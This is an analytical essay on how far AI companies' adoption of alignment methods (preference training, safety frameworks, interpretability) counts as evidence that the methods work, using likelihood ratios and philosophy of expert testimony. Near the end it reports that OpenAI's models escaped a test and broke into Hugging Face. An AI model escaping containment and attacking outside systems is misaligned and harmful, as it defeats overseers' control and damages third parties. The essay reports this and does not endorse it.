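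The tied company is more likely than the outsider to adopt a good method, but its adoption is poor evidence that a method is good because it is also very likely to adopt a bad one. Adding more tied companies hardly helps. If three of them separately decided to adopt the method, the combined ratio would be about 1.18, and the observer would be 54 percent confident that the method is good. It would take about twenty to match one outsider.

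### When the second expert follows the first

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general version of this problem for people who have to choose between experts they can't assess themselves. He asks whether a view becomes more credible when more experts hold it. His first example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a layperson who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

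His proof uses the likelihood ratio. Call the experts X and Y, and the hypothesis H. The ratio for both of them believing H is

[P(X believes H | H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H)] / [P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)].

If Y always follows X, both of the factors that involve Y equal 1, and the expression reduces to the ratio for X alone. Goldman shows that Y's agreement can also add nothing when Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent. As long as the figure is the same whether H is true or false, the two factors cancel. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A company founded to do alignment work comes close to this description, with the field's own researchers in the role of X.

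Most real companies fall somewhere between copying and deciding for themselves. Suppose two outsiders both adopt a method, and each would adopt it with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false. With probability r the second company merely does what the first one did, and both then adopt with probability p or q. With probability 1 − r it decides alone, and both adopt with probability p² or q². The ratio for the two adoptions together is

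[rp + (1 − r)p²] / [rq + (1 − r)q²].

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, as before, it comes out like this:

| Probability that the second company merely follows (r) | Ratio for both adoptions | Observer's probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |

The second adoption loses most of its value as evidence early, as r rises from zero. A one-in-ten chance that the second company is copying already removes almost a quarter of the ratio. At r = 0.5, the second adoption multiplies the odds by only 1.33, while an independent one would triple them. The formula also applies when an observer doesn't know whether the second company copies. If she knows that it either always copies or never does, and thinks each equally likely, she should use r = 0.5.

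Companies with founding ties may never copy one another, and may even dislike one another, as Altman and Musk disliked DeepMind's lead. But Goldman points out that two people in the same intellectual field often get their views from some third person or group, even if neither has influenced the other. The calculation is the same whether they follow the same company or had the same teachers.

On Goldman's account, a second person's agreement can add evidence in two ways. The second person can reach the conclusion without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or they can listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections the first person never considered, and agree only after answering them. This second route matters a great deal here, because almost everyone in AI who came to worry about losing control of it first met the idea in someone else's writing.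 A company that heard the argument from the safety community and tried hard to refute it before accepting it would still supply new evidence.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example is not generally true, and that the formal proof depends on an assumption Goldman isn't entitled to make. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leaders well. If a thousand people with a good eye for doctors all go to the same doctor, their choice is evidence of her skill, even though none of them knows any medicine. Similarly, if an outside company hired the best alignment researchers it could find and followed their advice, its choice of whom to trust would be some evidence that they were right. This argument gives less support to a company whose founders were friends and housemates of the researchers they relied on, since they were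 hardly choosing among strangers.

Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts for only as much as one of them would alone. Two careful accountants will very probably get the same total, but their agreement still counts for something because either might catch the other's slip. For founders who announced their purpose when they started the company, agreement was almost certain in advance.

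### Witnesses who put their heads together

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, explain independence with a murder story. One witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but that is weak evidence that they are true if the witnesses conferred beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and the second and third inferred the knife and the affair from it.

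Both failures could happen with AI companies. Researchers who learned the subject on the same forums have in effect consulted each other, though without intending to mislead anyone. The second failure can occur if several companies adopt a method after reading one impressive paper. Each announcement then looks like a separate finding, but only one group ran the experiment.

Bovens and Hartmann measure the reliability of a witness's report as 1 − q/p, where p is the witness's rate of true positives and q is the rate of false positives. The measure is 0 for a witness who answers at random and 1 for one who never gives a false positive. The outsider described above scores 0.67 and the tied company 0.05, so the tied company is barely more informative about alignment methods than a witness who answers at random.

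*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) shows that two positive reports from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than two from independent instruments. In one worked case, two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent, while two from separate instruments raise it only to 77 percent. Repeated positive reports from a doubtful instrument are a sign that it is working, and this can outweigh the benefit of independence.

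Someone could use this exception to defend the tied companies, arguing that a single community shows it is reliable when it keeps getting good results. But separate instruments do better whenever 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1, where a is the chance that a broken instrument gives a positive reading and r is now the prior probability that the instrument is reliable. In the worked case both were 0.2, so the left side was 1.28 and the single instrument did better. If a company would adopt alignment methods 90 percent of the time regardless of their merit, a is about 0.9 and the left side can never exceed 0.2. The exception therefore doesn't cover companies with founding ties, because those ties make them likely to adopt the methods whatever their merit.

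The same paper contains a result that is even less favorable to such companies. When an instrument is probably unreliable and tends to give positive readings anyway, a second positive reading about a different prediction can lower confidence in the hypothesis, because it suggests that the instrument is unreliable. Similarly, if a laboratory adopted every proposal its friends made, an observer might reasonably doubt that its decisions were good evidence of the proposals' merit.

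Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable source as one that answers at random. A founding tie is more like a consistent bias in one direction. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, a 2013 reply to their work, found that independent sources regain their advantage when the model treats unreliable ones as systematically biased. But it also supported their conclusion that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation when a model allows for degrees of independence.

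### Twelve models with the same mistake

A set of results can share a hidden error even if the people who produced them neither colluded nor agreed. Wimsatt's main example comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers had long debated whether natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists on both sides built twelve mathematical models, nearly all of which implied that group selection would seldom matter. This result looked very secure until the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

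Wade reexamined the models and found five simplifying assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. Each assumption was biologically wrong and reduced the effect of group selection. Wimsatt blames the modellers' habit of explaining groups by their individual members, which led supporters and opponents of group selection to make the same mistakes.

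Founding ties are only one way companies' judgements can depend on one another. Two companies with different founders, in different countries, may still train similar models on similar data and test them on the same benchmarks. Stegenga and Menon explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. An observer who checks only who owns the companies will miss some of the dependence.

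AI safety researchers may share a habit of reducing complicated harms to one score. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including technical ones, complained of this habit. Technical researchers also valued studies of human subjects less than other researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines. If reducing harms to one score is a mistake, a company could adopt a safety method, see its models' scores improve and still be wrong about the harm, as would an outsider who used the same score.

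Wimsatt's arithmetic also shows why independence matters. If three outsiders would each adopt a useless method with probability 0.2, and their errors were independent, all three would adopt it less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If one shared assumption caused all three errors, all three would adopt it 20 percent of the time.

### Where an idea came from

Discounting a company's adoption of AI safety ideas because the company shares the field's origins looks at first like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is justified. An open textbook from the University of Groningen gives the example of someone who thinks the Volkswagen Beetle is a terrible car because Hitler designed it. Some critics of the AI safety community make the same mistake when they reject alignment research because its early donors were rich men who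 read the same blogs.

But the argument being discounted is itself about origins. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes a legitimate form of reasoning which infers that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Citing adoption as proof that alignment methods work is reasoning of this kind, since it assumes that companies use the methods because they work. Klement adds that a better explanation of how the belief arose can refute such an argument. Founding ties between the companies and the field provide another explanation of why the companies adopted these methods.

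*The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the safety community's forum LessWrong, makes a similar point. It observes that people trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how it searches for moves, not because they can judge the move themselves. Someone who relies on a company's verdict on alignment likewise can't judge it directly, and has to ask how the company reached it.

People disagree about how much explaining where a belief came from can weaken the case for it. Some psychologists explain religious belief as a by-product of the human tendency to sense an unseen person behind a rustle of leaves, and they sometimes reassure readers that this leaves open whether God exists. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests they may say this out of politeness. But they are right that such an explanation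 can remove a reason to believe something without supplying a reason to disbelieve it. For example, the tied company's ratio of 1.06 never takes the observer's probability below the 50 percent she started with. If she had other good evidence for the method, such as experiments that anyone can repeat, the explanation would not weaken it.

### The people who know most

Insiders may be better judges. Anthropic's alignment researchers have spent years on the subject and can see data that nobody outside the company can. An observer who listens only to outsiders may end up trusting people who know much less.

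This is a good objection to any rule that gives insiders no weight, but the likelihood ratio is not such a rule. It depends on the probability that the company would adopt the method if the claim were false. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's researchers would notice and drop a useless method about half the time should replace 0.90 with 0.50. The ratio then rises to 1.9, and the observer's confidence in the claim rises to 66 percent. At 0.30, the company's adoption would be slightly stronger evidence than the outsider's. The tie is only a reason to suspect that this probability is high.

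Every science has this problem to some extent. Evolutionary biologists train and agree with one another, but Goldman still thinks a layperson should trust them over creationists, even if creationists were more numerous, because creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. Biologists can make a career by showing that a colleague is wrong, but alignment researchers so far have a weaker tradition of challenging one another. Navaie found no outside checks in a small sample of papers, though nine in ten of them discussed their own limits seriously.

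Shared origins make a company's decision to use a technique weaker evidence, but this discount does not apply to the reasons experts give. If Anthropic publishes an experiment in enough detail for a rival to repeat it, the result is as reliable as its method, no matter who paid for it.

### Founders persuaded before they had any tie

Jaan Tallinn doubted that AI was dangerous until Yudkowsky convinced him in 2009, and nobody in the field was paying him to change his mind. If the arguments persuaded the founders and funders when they were still outsiders, it seems unfair to always treat them as insiders.

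The fact that these founders and funders were persuaded does count as evidence, but only once, at the time it happened. An observer who has already given some weight to Tallinn's change of mind shouldn't add more when a company he funds hires alignment researchers, because the hiring follows from that change of mind.

An observer who treats a company's adoption of an argument as evidence for it also has to consider the people who were not persuaded. Suppose 500 able and well-connected people hear an argument, and that a sound argument would persuade 3 percent of them and an unsound one 1 percent. If she picks one of the 500 at random and finds that he is persuaded, that result is three times as likely if the argument is sound. But if she only hears that somebody was persuaded and started a company, she has learned almost nothing, because an unsound argument would persuade at least one of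 the 500 more than 99 percent of the time. People who found a company to make AI safe are, nearly by definition, among those the argument convinced. To judge the argument, she needs to know what proportion of those who heard it were persuaded, and she can't learn that from a few famous converts.

A founder's agreement deserves more weight if the founder first looked for flaws in the safety community's arguments. Sutskever's fair restatement of the safety community's case against open publication resembles Goldman's second route, in which a person hears the reasons and tests them before agreeing.

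### Costs and reversals

A tied company can give strong evidence when it does something that its founders' beliefs did not make nearly certain, most obviously when it drops a method. In the example above, the tied company fails to adopt a sound method with probability 0.05 and an unsound one with probability 0.10. The ratio for a refusal is 0.5, which should lower an observer's confidence that the method is sound from 50 percent to 33 percent. The outsider's refusal has the same ratio (0.4/0.8), so with these numbers the two refusals are equally strong evidence against the method, although the tied company's adoption is much weaker evidence for it than the outsider's.

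Medical research has a rough parallel. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues' study of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Part of the gap may arise because companies mostly test drugs that already look promising. Still, readers have good reason to take an unfavourable report from the manufacturer seriously.

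The reason for a reversal affects what it proves. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought its rivals would carry on without it. That decision shows how hard the promise was to keep, but it is very little evidence of whether pausing would have made anyone safer.

When a company delays a product for safety's sake, the delay is good evidence that its leaders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people often make sacrifices for false beliefs. A sacrifice is evidence about whether a claim is true only when it gives the company a reason to check the claim. For example, if a laboratory uses a tenth of its computing power on a safety method every month, an engineer who wants that computing power for something else will eventually ask what the method achieves.

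### Four things a company can do

Companies can endorse alignment research, fund it, use it, or keep using it even when that puts them at a disadvantage, and these actions differ greatly in strength as evidence. The table gives an illustrative ratio for each. The "uses" row comes from the two companies above. The other figures are guesses, and only their order matters.

| Action | Outsider: probability if claim true / false | Ratio | Tied company: probability if claim true / false | Ratio |
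|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 0.70 / 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Funds | 0.50 / 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Uses | 0.60 / 0.20 | 3 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Keeps using at a cost | 0.40 / 0.05 | 8 | 0.70 / 0.35 | 2 |

Endorsement ranks last as evidence because it takes little effort and has too many other possible explanations. A chief executive may sign a statement to please staff, reassure politicians or recruit. Funders can encourage endorsements too. Open Philanthropy, for example, hoped its 2017 grant to OpenAI would make safety work look legitimate.

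Funding research costs a company money, but the company may never read the results. A large company may also fund alignment work as insurance in case the field turns out to be right, which shows only that it doesn't think the idea is absurd. Paying hostile researchers to test the company's own products and publish what they find is an exception, and it is better evidence than using a cheap method that nobody has examined.

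A company's use of a safety method is much better evidence that the method works than its endorsement, because engineers have to make the method work and can see when it doesn't. Use is still ambiguous evidence when the method also pleases customers, as preference training does, because the company may have adopted it for that reason.

A company's continued use of a method that slows releases, uses scarce computing and brings in no customers is the strongest evidence that adoption provides, because the company has had time to learn what the method does and has a reason to stop. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate a similar idea with Lyme disease. Vomiting and fever fit many illnesses, while a recent tick bite and the characteristic rash fit few besides Lyme. Endorsement is like the fever because vanity or marketing could also explain it. Continued use of such a method is closer to the rash, since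 those motives don't explain it well.

Even so, the tied company's ratio in that row is only 2, below the outsider's ratio for ordinary use. Founders who have hired hundreds of people on the promise of safe AI would also face resignations and bad publicity if they abandoned a safety method. Keeping the method is therefore evidence only to the extent that the burden of using it exceeds the harm of dropping it. For a company with a public reputation for caution, that difference may be small or even negative.

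## Adoption by companies with and without founding ties

Companies with no founding ties to the AI safety community now use some of its methods, and their decisions are better evidence than Anthropic's that those methods are useful. Nearly all of them use preference training. Some have also published safety frameworks, mostly after governments asked for them. There is little sign that they do much safety research that doesn't help sell products.

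### Who counts as an outsider

Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese technology group Alibaba are older than the safety community. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot both date from 2023, and neither has a known founder or first investor from the community. Meta has no founding tie. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Peter Thiel was its first outside investor, but both got involved in 2004, before either is known to have given money to AI safety.

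Microsoft and Amazon are older than OpenAI and Anthropic but not fully independent of them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so each could copy safety practices from a company it already funded. Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba are clearer examples of independent companies.

### Preference training, from backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. Someone has to write the rule that gives out the reward, and nobody knows how to write one for a goal like answering questions helpfully. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the computer learn the rule from people instead. They showed a person two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to predict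 the answers. If it gave clip A a total reward of R₁ and clip B a total of R₂, it took the probability that the person would choose A to be

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of 1 in predicted reward means a 73 percent chance that the person picks that clip, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusted the network's predicted rewards to fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the program trained to maximise the predicted reward, and people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour.

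The researchers tried this on simulated robots and old Atari games. Contractors given a sentence or two of instructions made most of the comparisons, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The program did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

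"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out of alignment research. Two of its six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, while the sixth, Tom Brown, listed no employer. Among the six were Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Shane Legg, the DeepMind founder who had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. They wrote that the difficulty of specifying goals lay behind recent concerns about misaligned AI, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among others.

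"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) credits a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Its contribution was to make the approach efficient enough to use with modern neural networks. A company that uses preference training today is using an older idea that safety researchers made practical, so its choice can't be credited entirely to the safety community's foresight.

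OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers the model had produced. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

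The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests of bias. The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by changing the training procedure.

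### Why preference training spread

This result mattered to companies selling chatbots because training on a few tens of thousands of prompts with human feedback had done more to please people than making the model over a hundred times larger. Meta later collected more than a million human comparisons for the chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba have all described preference training, or a variant in which an AI model does some of the comparing, in reports on their models.

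*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the obvious explanation for companies' adoption of preference training. According to the paper, the method began as a safety technique, but its largest benefit to companies is that it makes AI systems much more helpful. It also makes embarrassing answers less likely.

Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba use preference training although they had no reason to please the AI safety community, and they would have dropped this expensive step if it made their products worse. Their continued use of it is strong evidence that human comparisons can teach a model to behave in ways people like, on tasks where people can tell good answers from bad ones. It is almost no evidence about whether advanced AI might escape human control, since a company that dismissed that danger would have used preference training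 too.

The method also relies on people to judge the answers. This is a known weakness that matters more as models improve, because people will find it harder to judge work that they don't fully understand. The 2017 experiments showed a mild version of what can go wrong with an imperfect reward. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

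### Researchers who took the methods with them

Staff can carry a practice from one company to another, which makes the second company's choice less independent. Jan Leike worked on preference training at DeepMind in 2017, jointly led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, and announced in 2024 that he would continue his safety research at Anthropic. Two of his InstructGPT co-authors had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for his own Alignment Research Center. These moves were all between organisations with ties to the community. Others went to companies without such ties: Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to co-found Mistral, and Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, went to run Microsoft's consumer AI division in 2024.

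Hiring someone from DeepMind can explain how an outside company heard about preference training and why it tried that method first. It is a much weaker explanation for why the company still pays for the method years later, when its own engineers have compared models trained with and without it. OpenAI and DeepMind also published the method, so other companies could copy it without hiring anyone. Staff movement therefore only slightly weakens the evidence on preference training. It matters more for practices that cost little and whose effects a company can't easily measure, such as publishing a policy.

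### Safety frameworks and the people behind them

Safety frameworks came from a much smaller group. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI systems into levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at the second level, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give little help that a search engine couldn't. Systems at the third level would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. Anthropic promised not to release such a system if expert testers could get it to do seriously dangerous things, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

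Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the idea a week later. Under its proposal, a good policy would name the dangerous abilities a developer could not yet handle, the protections it needed, the tests that would give early warning, what it would do if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check its compliance. For example, a developer whose next model might help someone make a biological weapon would need strong security against theft of the model before building it.

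METR thanked Paul Christiano for much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic promised to consult before changing its policy, so the idea's main designer was supposed to help oversee its first use. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic's adoption of the policy is therefore almost no evidence that other people found the idea convincing.

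METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and didn't want frameworks to replace regulation. It also foresaw that careful companies might stop while careless ones went ahead. It suggested that a developer could keep scaling if it thought the danger from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had run out of other ways to prevent it, as long as it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework to the same month, and four more versions have followed.

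### The Seoul pledge

The British government took up the idea within weeks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was heartened by this support and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. In May 2024, 16 technology companies signed a set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company also promised to say at what level it would find risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

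METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the best-known founding ties. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Over half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

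The dates suggest that the pledge mattered more than conviction. Meta and Amazon could have published frameworks in 2023 or early 2024 if they had independently decided they were a good idea, but neither did. Four more organisations joined the 16 original signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers all 20. Twelve had published a framework, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. So every company on METR's list with a framework had signed the pledge. Alibaba and Moonshot didn't sign, and neither is on the list.

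Signing did not guarantee a framework either, and Mistral was one of the six signatories that had not published one. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found a similar pattern in earlier voluntary commitments. Companies had done the most to mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and the least to protect their models from theft. Good security costs more than watermarking and, unlike watermarks, is mostly invisible to the public.

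Public comparison can also push companies to imitate each other without changing their views. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that once one company commits to something, others can no longer easily call it impractical. Anthropic had hoped for this effect, which it called a "race to the top", and it may well be good for safety. But when a company adopts a framework because its rivals have, its adoption is little evidence that frameworks work.

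### Frameworks as a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. To show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, companies can sign a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

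When a law requires a company to publish a framework, the framework is not evidence of what the company believes. The decision to require one is more interesting, because legislators in three states had little connection to the safety community and still thought frameworks worth requiring. But their decision is only weak evidence that frameworks reduce risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the California law as a way to generate more evidence about the risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies can check their claims, which is a sensible approach when legislators don't yet know what works.

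The AI safety community had some part in this process. Open Philanthropy had largely funded GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote *Trust but Verify* with twelve others, had earlier helped write the state report that first outlined California's approach. This year he left Anthropic's Trust to work for the company.

OpenAI, which has a founding tie to the safety community, opposed California's Senate Bill 53 for commercial or practical reasons, although the bill was based on one of that community's favourite ideas. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to strengthen the law. The accident makes this reversal better evidence than OpenAI's first framework was, but it also gave the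 company a strong reason to look cooperative.

### What the outsiders' frameworks leave out

The frameworks differ in the dangers they cover, according to METR's list. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are all ways people might misuse AI. It doesn't cover AI systems that pursue their own goals, which the safety community worries about most. Google DeepMind's includes misalignment. Among the outsiders' frameworks, Microsoft's includes advanced autonomy and Amazon's includes AI that automates AI research, so both come closer to the community's concerns than Meta's does. Microsoft and Amazon are also the two outsiders that invested in tied companies.

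Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development as well as its release, while Amazon's sets them only for release. Halting development would be far more expensive, so these clauses are some of the best evidence that companies without founding ties to the safety community take severe risks seriously. The evidence is weaker because the companies keep so much discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like a pause, and don't make clear who has the final say. Several also measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so standards could slip across the industry at once.

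Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they did, and young industries tend to do badly against the standards of older ones. But measures against loss of control were weak in nearly every framework, and companies typically described open research problems where a reader would expect safeguards.

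Frameworks therefore pass the test only in part. Companies with no founding tie accept that their models could help someone carry out a terrible attack, and have said in writing that they would respond. Their frameworks give much less support to the idea that AI might escape control. There is also no good evidence yet that any framework works. The strongest support would be an outside company delaying a valuable model because its framework required it to.

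### The difficult case of xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, long after he had funded AI safety research and helped start OpenAI, so xAI has a founding tie as defined here. It has also published a framework that, unlike Meta's, covers loss of control as well as misuse.

The rest of xAI's record is poor. METR found no conditions in xAI's framework for halting development, and the company wrote that it "may utilize" the thresholds it set out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), xAI describes its safeguards, such as safety training and input and output filters, only at a high level. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, like DeepSeek and Mistral, received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute belongs to the safety community and shares its view of good practice,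 which may help Anthropic, the overall leader. But it had no obvious reason to be harsh on xAI, since Musk had funded its first grants.

xAI's record differs more from Anthropic's than we would expect if a founding tie made adoption nearly certain. This suggests that a founder's worry about AI doesn't determine what his company does, and that Anthropic's conduct depends partly on choices its leaders could have made differently. That makes Anthropic's adoption slightly more informative than the illustrative likelihood ratios suggested. But xAI is only one company, and Musk had always worried at least as much about who would own advanced AI as about how to control it. He may not have shared the belief that makes other tied companies predictable.

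Someone could instead class xAI as an outsider because Musk came to the subject from the car and rocket industries. Its framework would then count as outside support for the idea, but of the weakest kind, because xAI, like Meta and Amazon, published its framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

### Research that doesn't sell products

Conviction should be easiest to see in alignment research with little commercial use. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers, counting a paper from the archive only if its first author worked at one of the three companies. They then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to a single topic.

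| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

Even at three companies with founding ties, most of this work could also help the business. The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Better human feedback makes chatbots more useful, robust systems can go into hospitals and cars, and companies need safety evaluations to satisfy regulators. Delaney and colleagues judged how each topic could affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They expected three topics to stay neglected: test models built to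 misbehave, safety when several AI systems interact, and new kinds of AI that are safe by design.

Interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network, is an exception. Customers hardly notice it, and its economic benefits are indirect. Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers counted in the review's discussion, though the review's main tally has 19. The reviewers suggest that Anthropic's large share may have more to do with its values and history than with the incentives of AI companies in general. If they are right, the research is good evidence that Anthropic's founders meant what they said, but it does little to show that other companies agree with them.

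The review's main limit is that it covered only companies with founding ties, so it can't show whether Meta or Microsoft would have looked different. It also left out unpublished work, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research secret, especially on how to resist attacks. The researchers initially missed some relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they corrected in September 2024.

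A newer count includes companies with and without founding ties. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. Safety research made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', after the researchers divided credit for joint papers.

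This is weak evidence that industry as a whole takes safety more seriously than universities do, because the category is very wide. It includes work on bias, privacy and false answers, which any company with customers needs. The companies' figures also combine Meta and Microsoft with the three tied companies. Google DeepMind, which the count merges with the rest of Google, published more papers than the other four combined. The database also has gaps. It contains an early version of the InstructGPT paper but not the famous one, and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

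Strauss and colleagues found that companies wrote mostly about training and testing models, and much less about what happens once people use them. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with risky areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to the influence of existential-risk thinking, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. They think this influence spread from company laboratories to universities. If so, a university's interest in alignment isn't necessarily independent support for it.

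Interpretability, the research Anthropic's founders cared about most, does not yet pass the test of adoption by outsiders. Neither count shows outsiders doing much of it, though that may be partly because nobody has looked closely.

### The ten companies compared

The table below omits preference training because all ten companies use some form of it. The frameworks are those METR listed in December 2025, and the last column gives the two counts of research papers in which each company appears.

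| Company | Founding tie | Safety framework | What it sets conditions for halting | Counts of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Development and release | Delaney and colleagues; Strauss and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Development and release | Delaney and colleagues; Strauss and colleagues |
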